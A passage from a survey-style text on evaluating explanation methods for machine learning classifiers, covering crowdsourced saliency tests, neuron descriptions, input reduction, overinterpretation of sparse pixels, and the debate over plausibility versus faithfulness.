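*Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021), also led by Lu, adapted the online game Peekaboom to pictures. One player uncovers parts of a picture and another guesses what it shows. In the study, a saliency method replaced the first player. A worker saw the 5% of pixels that the method ranked highest and chose among the correct label, several wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", more pixels appeared and the worker tried again.

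The researchers compared four methods and a random ranking on an image classifier called ResNet50. They used 300 pictures of food from 30 classes and 950 pictures of animals from 95. Ten workers judged each combination of picture and method, about 3,200 workers in all. The score is the area under the curve that plots accuracy against the share of pixels shown:

AUC = Σ ½ (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁)(aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the accuracy when a share rᵢ of the pixels is visible. A method scores highly if people recognise the object early.

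| Method | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random pixels | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Grad-CAM did best on food images by a wide margin. It rates large areas of the picture, so it uncovers connected patches, while the other methods tend to pick out scattered pixels and edges. Its lead over scattered random pixels may therefore be partly because unbroken patches are easier to recognize. Repeated attempts also raise all the scores somewhat, since workers can rule out labels they have already guessed wrongly.

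The study ran four automated measures on the same methods and datasets, so its comparison with people is much more direct than the one for text. Each measure deletes either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels. Two delete them from the test pictures and leave the model unchanged. The other two delete them from the training pictures, train a new model and test it on complete pictures. Five methods form ten pairs, so one can count how many pairs each measure ranks in the opposite order from people.

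| Automated measure | Pairs reversed, food | Pairs reversed, animals |
|---|---|---|
| Delete lowest-ranked pixels, same model | 1 | 1 |
| Delete lowest-ranked pixels, retrain | 2 | 1 |
| Delete highest-ranked pixels, retrain | 1 | 2 |
| Delete highest-ranked pixels, same model | 4 | 4 |

Three of the four measures came close to the human ranking, but none reproduced it exactly. The differences among those three are too small to choose between them. The fourth is clearly worse. On food, it ranked Grad-CAM last, below random pixels, although people did best with Grad-CAM.

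This outlier works like comprehensiveness, since it removes the important part and tests the unchanged model, while the measure in the first row works like sufficiency. The measure resembling sufficiency agreed much better with people for pictures, but comprehensiveness agreed better for text once LIME was left out. Neither measure can replace readers without first being checked on the kind of material in question.

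### Descriptions of single neurons

Oikarinen and colleagues used crowd workers to evaluate a different kind of explanation, short descriptions of single neurons in image models. A neuron is an internal unit of the model that produces a number, its activation, for each picture. A description such as "lizard" is correct if the activation is high when a picture contains a lizard.

Earlier studies showed workers the pictures that activated a neuron most and asked how well the description fitted them. This method misses descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the description "animal" fits all its top pictures but wrongly implies that it also responds to cats. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore showed workers 15 pictures at a time and asked which ones contained the described thing. They then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations,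 which would be 1 for a perfect description.

Labelling every picture in the dataset would have cost about $600 per description. Most things appear in few pictures, so a small random sample might contain no lizards, for example. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate which pictures would be most informative. They sampled those more often and corrected for this in the calculation, which cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30. In the main study, two workers judged each of 90 pictures per description. This cost $0.72 per description, or $720 in total for five methods and 100 neurons in each of two models.

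| Method | ResNet-50, automated | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B-16, automated | ViT-B-16, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| DnD | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

In the automated columns, SigLIP rather than people labelled the pictures. For ViT-B-16, the methods rank in the same order either way. For ResNet-50, DnD moves from fourth place to second when people do the labelling, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect is well within the margin of error. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the order is stable and that the automated evaluation is reliable.

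That agreement is not fully independent, because SigLIP selected the pictures people saw and the winning version of Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to produce its descriptions. The human columns above don't use SigLIP to combine the workers' answers. In those columns, Linear Explanations still comes first for both models, but it leads the runner-up by only about 1.2 standard errors in each case.

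Workers in this design only report what is in a picture, and researchers compare those reports with the neuron's behaviour. The workers never judge an explanation or guess what a model will do, so a vague description gains nothing by sounding convincing. The method needs a description that applies to many pictures, so researchers can't use it to check the leftover words of one review, which aren't a claim about other reviews.

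## What people's answers do not show about the model

People chose the right label for 47% of the reduced entailment pairs and 19.2% of the sparsest CIFAR-10 pictures, while the models kept their original answers. A gap like this has at least four possible causes:

- The model relies on a real pattern that people don't use, such as a word that happens to be common in one class of the training data.
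- The model has no good grounds for its answer to the fragment, but is overconfident on inputs unlike its training data.
- The reduction procedure searched through so many fragments that it found an odd one on which the model happens to keep its answer.
- The test was too hard or badly run, so people would have failed on readable fragments as well.

A low score looks the same in each case, so separating them takes further checks, most of them on the model.

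| Possible cause | Further check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern people don't use | Add the fragment's words to other complete inputs | Predictions move towards the same label |
| Overconfidence | Give the model inputs with no sensible answer, such as words from unrelated questions | Confidence stays high |
| An odd corner case | Run the model on many random fragments, and a second model on the reduced ones | Random fragments rarely keep the answer, and the second model changes it |
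| A faulty test | Mix in complete inputs and some obviously readable fragments | People fail on those too |

More than one cause can apply to the same study. In the entailment test, people often failed on the complete neutral pairs too, so some of the difficulty came from the task or its labels. Workers did well on the complete versions of the passage questions, so the same explanation does not fit there.

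### What overconfidence explains

Feng and colleagues attribute much of what they found to overconfidence. They compare their fragments to "rubbish examples", a term from research on images for inputs that a person would not place in any class but that a model labels with high confidence. Models are ordinarily trained only on inputs that have a correct label, which would explain why the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9 after the Broncos question became unanswerable.

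Overfitting is one suspected cause of overconfidence. Late in training, a model can reduce its training error by making its probabilities more extreme, without becoming more accurate on new examples. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the reduction on versions of the DrQA model saved after every round of training. The earlier versions gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not have solved the problem.

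Another common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number chosen to bring its confidence into line with its accuracy. Feng and colleagues doubted that this would help with particular inputs such as their fragments. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports a test of the method on image classifiers. For a small network called ResNet20, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.91% to 0.91%. The sufficient input subsets grew slightly, but the paper still describes them as meaningless.

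Overconfidence can explain why the DrQA model gave its answer to the reduced question "did" a probability of 0.91, but not why the answer stayed the same. Input reduction stops only when the top label changes, and a classifier has a top label even when its probabilities are nearly equal. Temperature scaling adjusts those probabilities without changing which label is highest.

With only three labels, many shortened inputs could keep their original label by chance. If each word of a seven-word hypothesis, shown alone, has an independent one-in-three chance of receiving the original label, the chance that at least one word does is 1 − (2/3)⁷, or 94%. A search for short fragments could therefore succeed on most hypotheses even if the model labeled single words at random.

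Luck probably does not explain the results on passage questions, because the model has to pick exactly the same stretch of text, and a 100-word passage contains 5,050 possible stretches. More likely, the model picks one stretch for almost any question, perhaps because that stretch looks like a typical answer. Running the model with an empty question, and again with an unrelated one, would show how often this happens.

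### Training new classifiers on the leftover pixels

If the selected pixels contained no information about a picture's class, a new classifier could not learn to use them. The overinterpretation study tested this by keeping only the selected 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 training and test picture, then training new networks on the reduced training pictures alone.

A ResNet20 trained in this way classified 92.49% of the matching sparse test pictures correctly, compared with 92.52% for one trained and tested on complete pictures. With 5% of the pixels chosen at random, accuracy was only 50.25%. The researchers conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical regularities of the dataset, which hold for new pictures even though people can't see them. They found something similar on the larger photographs of ImageNet, where an Inception v3 network reached 71.4% when trained and tested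 on 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% for a version trained on complete photographs.

The researchers also trained networks on pixels that a network of a different design had selected:

| Pixels selected by | That design's accuracy on complete pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
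| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| Random choice | | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The researchers take the success of these swaps as evidence that the pixels are not specific to one design. But the new networks' accuracy depends mostly on which network selected the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. A ResNet20 trained on only the twentieth of each picture selected by a ResNet18 reached 94.88% accuracy, higher than a ResNet20 achieves with complete pictures, so the selection must have added something. It could have added information about the ResNet18's prediction, because the ResNet18 had processed the whole picture before the search chose those pixels.

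The researchers selected pixels for the class that the ResNet18 predicted, so that the selection could not reveal the true class of a misclassified picture. The selection could still reveal the predicted class, and a new network that only recovered the ResNet18's predictions would be right about 95% of the time.

The selection of words can reveal a model's prediction in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined models that select a rationale and then predict the label from it. They trained a separate network to guess the model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. It correctly guessed 69.1% of one model's decisions on film reviews, where chance was 50%, and 42.4% of another's on news topics, where chance was 25%. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that these results show the models could have used the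 positions, but don't prove that they did.

A researcher could run the same check on the sparse pictures by training a network on black-and-white maps showing only which positions were selected, and measuring its accuracy. Counting how often the new network repeats the selecting network's mistakes would also help, because a network that had learned only about the objects should not repeat them especially often.

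Even with this doubt, the retraining result counts against the version of the corner-case explanation in which the search reaches an unrelated, arbitrary result for each picture. If that were true, the new networks could not have learned from training pictures and then succeeded on test pictures. It is less clear whether the regularity lies in the photographs themselves or in how the selecting network responds to them.

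The retrained networks did badly on complete pictures. The ResNet20 trained on selected pixels reached 21.0% accuracy, while one trained on random pixels reached 38.7%. Average accuracy was lower for selected pixels in five of the six comparisons. The researchers caution that complete pictures are very different from these networks' training images, and that a network trained on sparse pictures may rely on different features from the original one. The experiment therefore can't show what the original network used in complete pictures.

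A model can learn a real pattern and still be overconfident when that pattern is the only evidence left. Feng and colleagues mention that hypotheses in their entailment dataset contain patterns that let a model predict the label without the premise, but they attribute their results primarily to poor estimates of uncertainty. They did not train new models on the reduced sentences, so their experiments can't show how much of the effect came from such patterns.

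### Whether another model can use the fragments

Transfer tests help to separate a pattern in the dataset from a quirk of one model. Feng and colleagues' second entailment model agreed with the first on 81.3% of the reduced hypotheses. A model that ignored the text would have agreed on a third of them on average, however it guessed, because the three classes were equally common. The second model therefore achieved 72% of the possible agreement above chance ((81.3 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3)).

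The selected pixels transferred much less well. Three other networks trained on complete pictures were only 25.8% to 29.2% accurate on the pixel subsets that the overinterpretation researchers had selected using one ResNet18. Chance accuracy with ten classes is 10%, so these networks achieved only 18% to 21% of the possible improvement over chance. The lowest figure came from another ResNet18 that differed from the first only in its random seed.

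The text result makes a corner case unlikely as the main explanation. A fragment that kept its label in one model by luck would keep it in the other only about a third of the time. Both models can't be giving every short hypothesis the same label, since that would also produce a match only a third of the time. More likely, both had learned similar associations between words and labels. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the two models agreed on the complete hypotheses, so some of the 18.7% disagreement may have nothing to do with the reduction.

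The pixels sufficient for classifying a picture seem to be largely specific to the individual network. The overinterpretation researchers infer that CIFAR-10 allows many different rules for classifying its pictures, and that each network learns its own. This would explain why a new network can learn to use the selected pixels, while a network trained on complete pictures mostly can't. Another possible explanation is that the selection encodes the first network's predictions, which another network could learn to decode only by training on such selections.

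When the researchers averaged the outputs of several networks, the combined classifier needed larger subsets of pixels than the individual networks did. This could be because each network relies on different pixels, so the combined classifier needs several of these patterns at once to become equally confident.

The difference between text and pictures may also come from how much the reduced inputs differ from the training data. A one-word hypothesis is still a word that the second model saw in training, but a picture with 95% of its pixels blank is unlike anything in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on complete pictures were right on about 10% of pictures reduced to random pixels, which is chance level. The other networks were only slightly more accurate on the selected pixels than on random ones.

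### The argument against human judgement

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither people's judgements of an explanation nor gold labels. Their argument has three steps:

1. People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful. If they understood the model well enough to do so, they wouldn't need the explanation.
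2. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to test against.
3. An explanation method should work equally well on right and wrong predictions. A test based on gold labels brings in people's beliefs about what the model should do, so it measures plausibility.

The first step holds when nobody knows how the model works. Researchers can get around it by building a model or a dataset with a known rule and checking whether an explanation matches that rule. Baer and colleagues' simulated AI had such a rule. But researchers then judge the explanation against the known rule and still don't need people's opinions of it, so this exception supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice.

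Jacovi and Goldberg's own survey of faithfulness tests, however, includes one that depends on people. A common assumption is that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Some explanations, such as a short list of rules, can be run on inputs to produce decisions, so a computer can count how often those decisions match the model's. Highlighted words can't be run this way, so Jacovi and Goldberg describe forward simulation by people for them.

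This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because their rule concerns people's judgements of an explanation's quality, and a worker who guesses a label from ten words isn't judging quality. But the same worry applies to the guess. It depends on the worker's existing beliefs as well as on the words, so a high score could come from either.

The problem with gold labels doesn't apply to input reduction, which never uses them. The human tests on reduced sentences and sparse pictures avoided it only because they left out examples the model got wrong.

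### What the model's own check establishes

Unlike with a rating or a heatmap, the researcher has already checked a reduced input against the model. The workers therefore help to decide whether the model had evidence that a person could accept, and don't have to judge whether the reduced input accurately represents the model.

The overinterpretation researchers defend their method on similar grounds. They did not want human ideas about pictures to influence which pixels they extracted. They argue that if a model relies on pixels that look like nonsense, a faithful method should return those pixels.

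This defence supports only the claim that the fragment is enough for the model to give this answer. It doesn't establish that the fragment is why the model gave that answer on the full input. For example, a classifier could label a review negative if it contains a negative word, and positive otherwise. It would label "The acting is superb" positive, and would still do so if reduction removed everything except "the". "The" would pass a sufficiency test at any threshold, but the classifier labelled the full review positive because it contained no negative words, which no selection of words from the review can show.

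Deleting the fragment from the full input, as a second check, shows that "the" was unnecessary. But deleting "superb" also leaves the label unchanged, so the check doesn't show the real rule. A researcher has to add or change words to find it. Replacing "superb" with "awful" would flip the label, but "purple" would not.

Word importance also shifts during a reduction, an effect Feng and colleagues call second-order sensitivity. After several deletions, the model may therefore be giving the same answer for different reasons.

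In their follow-up paper, Jacovi and Goldberg propose a procedure that makes the limited claim explicit. They call it predict-select-verify:

1. The model makes its prediction from the full text.
2. A second component selects words from the text.
3. The model reads only those words, and the selection counts as valid only if the prediction is the same.

Input reduction follows the same order. Jacovi and Goldberg say the procedure guarantees that the selected words support the decision, but they don't claim that the selection contains all the evidence the model used.

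They also prepared their model for the third step by training it on texts in which only randomly chosen words were visible, so incomplete texts were not entirely new to it. The models whose inputs Feng and colleagues reduced had no such training at first.

The overinterpretation researchers also trained networks on pictures with about a fifth of the pixels randomly removed. For ResNet20, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92.5% to 91.0%, but raised it from 69.4% to 75.5% on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. When tested in the same way, the networks needed larger subsets to reach the same confidence than networks trained on complete pictures. So a tiny subset may partly reflect a network's lack of training on incomplete pictures. Repeating the human test with one of these networks would show whether its larger subsets are also easier for people to recognise.

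### High scores for unfaithful explanations

People can also do well with words that had little to do with the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review whose writer found a film about Iran's history interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. A model wrongly labels the review negative, mainly because "Iran" often appeared in negative reviews in its training data. But the component that selects the explanation has learned to imitate people, who would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it selects "disappointed".

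A crowd worker who reads "disappointed" will choose "negative" and agree with the model. The explanation would get a perfect score even though the model is biased. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the full review would reveal the bias, because the prediction would become positive.

People also fill in what is missing from a reduced question. After further training, one of Feng and colleagues' questions shrank to "What Tesla establish experiments?" The original question was what Tesla established following his Colorado experiments. A person can guess the missing connection and look for something that came after the experiments, while the model may have just matched "establish" with a nearby word in the passage. Both arrive at the same answer, so the worker's success doesn't show that the model understood the relation between the words.

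Prior beliefs can have a similar effect. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by whether the reasons support it. Someone who already agrees with a prediction may accept a weak explanation of it. In a recognition test, workers don't see the prediction, but their expectations can still guide their guesses. If "sequel" is the only informative word left from a film review, many people might choose "negative" because they expect sequels to be bad. They would be right about most negative reviews of sequels without learning anything about the reviewer's opinion.

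A researcher can test for this by including equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews of sequels. If people recognise only the unfavourable ones, the score comes from their expectations. For questions about passages, a researcher can replace real names with invented ones, so a football fan can't answer the Broncos question from memory.

Jacovi and Goldberg cite 2019 research by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts were prone to trust explanations too much. They think the worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may decide about the defendant's liberty for reasons that the model never used.

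An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. If the system is right 80% of the time, users who accept every answer will be too, while users who reject answers with highlighted punctuation will make no mistakes. The highlights are useful, but they misrepresent which words influenced the answer.

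### Training models to give explanations people like

Training a model to produce plausible explanations can widen the gap between how its explanations look and how it behaves. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured this with a model that had to name items of clothing pictured on photographic backgrounds. In some versions of the dataset, the researchers added a shortcut that usually indicated the class: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture.

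The researchers compared two ways of steering a model away from the shortcut. The first acts on the explanation, penalizing the model during training if its saliency map gives weight to anything outside the item of clothing or doesn't match the item's outline. The second acts on the picture, for example by also training the model on versions that show only the clothing. The researchers then tested the models on pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

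Methods that act on the explanation raised a measure of plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that act on the picture raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the models rely more on the clothing. The accuracy gains are probably somewhat overstated for both kinds of method, because the researchers chose each method's strength by its accuracy on the same test they used to report the results.

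To find out what the models relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues showed them the clothing without the shortcut, and the shortcut without the clothing. They then calculated

foreground preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

If a model scores 70% on clothing alone and 40% on the shortcut alone, its preference for clothing is 30 points. A negative value means the shortcut is the more useful cue for the model. This measure needs no saliency map or human opinion, but researchers must know the shortcut in advance, and they usually don't outside an artificial dataset.

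The researchers measured plausibility as agreement with the outline of the clothing, so nobody read the explanations in this study. But crowd workers would presumably prefer a map that highlights a shirt to one that highlights a coloured square. They would then favour the training methods that changed the models' behaviour least.

### Whether plausibility should be a goal

Researchers still disagree about how much plausibility matters. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) consider it as important as faithfulness. They argue that explanations are for people, and that even one that isn't strictly faithful may give users valuable insights. They therefore test explanations of image classifiers partly by how well the explanations match where people look.

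Their results show that an explanation can both match human attention and be faithful to the model. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their method RFEM-Class matched people's gaze better than its competitors and also did best on the tests of faithfulness. On a second dataset, which recorded where people pointed with a mouse, a method called AttnLRP located the main points of human attention no better than chance by one measure (0.494, where chance is 0.5). Yet it narrowly had the best score when the researchers removed the highlighted parts and tracked the fall in the model's confidence (0.312 against 0.321 for RFEM-Class, where lower is better).

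Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, defends models whose evidence differs from people's. He tested Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model that answers questions about pictures. When asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, people looked at the player, while the model's answer depended on the clay surface and the lines. The surface is arguably better evidence than the player. When asked whether a boat was moving forward or backward, people looked at the boat, while the model used the oars and the splash. The model answered both questions correctly.

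These are two selected examples, and people's attention maps did better than Shen's own method in another of his tests. He removed the 30% of each picture ranked most important, first by his method and then by the human maps, and the model's confidence fell further with the human maps. Confidence also recovered more when he restored parts of a blurred picture in the order given by the human maps. The two kinds of map had a rank correlation of only 0.25. So the regions people looked at mattered a great deal to this model, and some of the apparent mismatch may come from the explanation method. The human maps may also have an advantage because they cover whole objects, and removing a whole object lowers confidence more than removing scattered patches.

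The choice of explanation method can reverse the conclusion. Shen cites earlier work that found a correlation of −0.20 on the same dataset and concluded that such models use very different parts of a picture from people. His method gave +0.25, although he used a different model and possibly different pictures. Researchers should therefore check whether several explanation methods give similar results about what a model used before attributing a mismatch with people to the model.

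Jacovi and Goldberg object to plausibility as a goal on ethical grounds. People who ask for an explanation usually want to understand a decision, but an explanation designed to be plausible is meant to persuade them that the decision was right. When the decision is wrong, a persuasive explanation conceals the mistake that a faithful one could reveal. Sun takes a middle position, treating plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness as complementary qualities that researchers need to measure separately. Sun also warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

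Some of the dispute comes from using "plausible" to mean both that people can follow an explanation and that the model's reasons resemble their own. People need the first but not the second. "The model gives the same answer when 'did' is the only word left in the question" is easy to understand, even though nobody would accept "did" as a good reason for the answer. A match with human gaze, or a worker's success in guessing the label, measures how closely the model's evidence resembles what people would use, not how well people understand what the model did.
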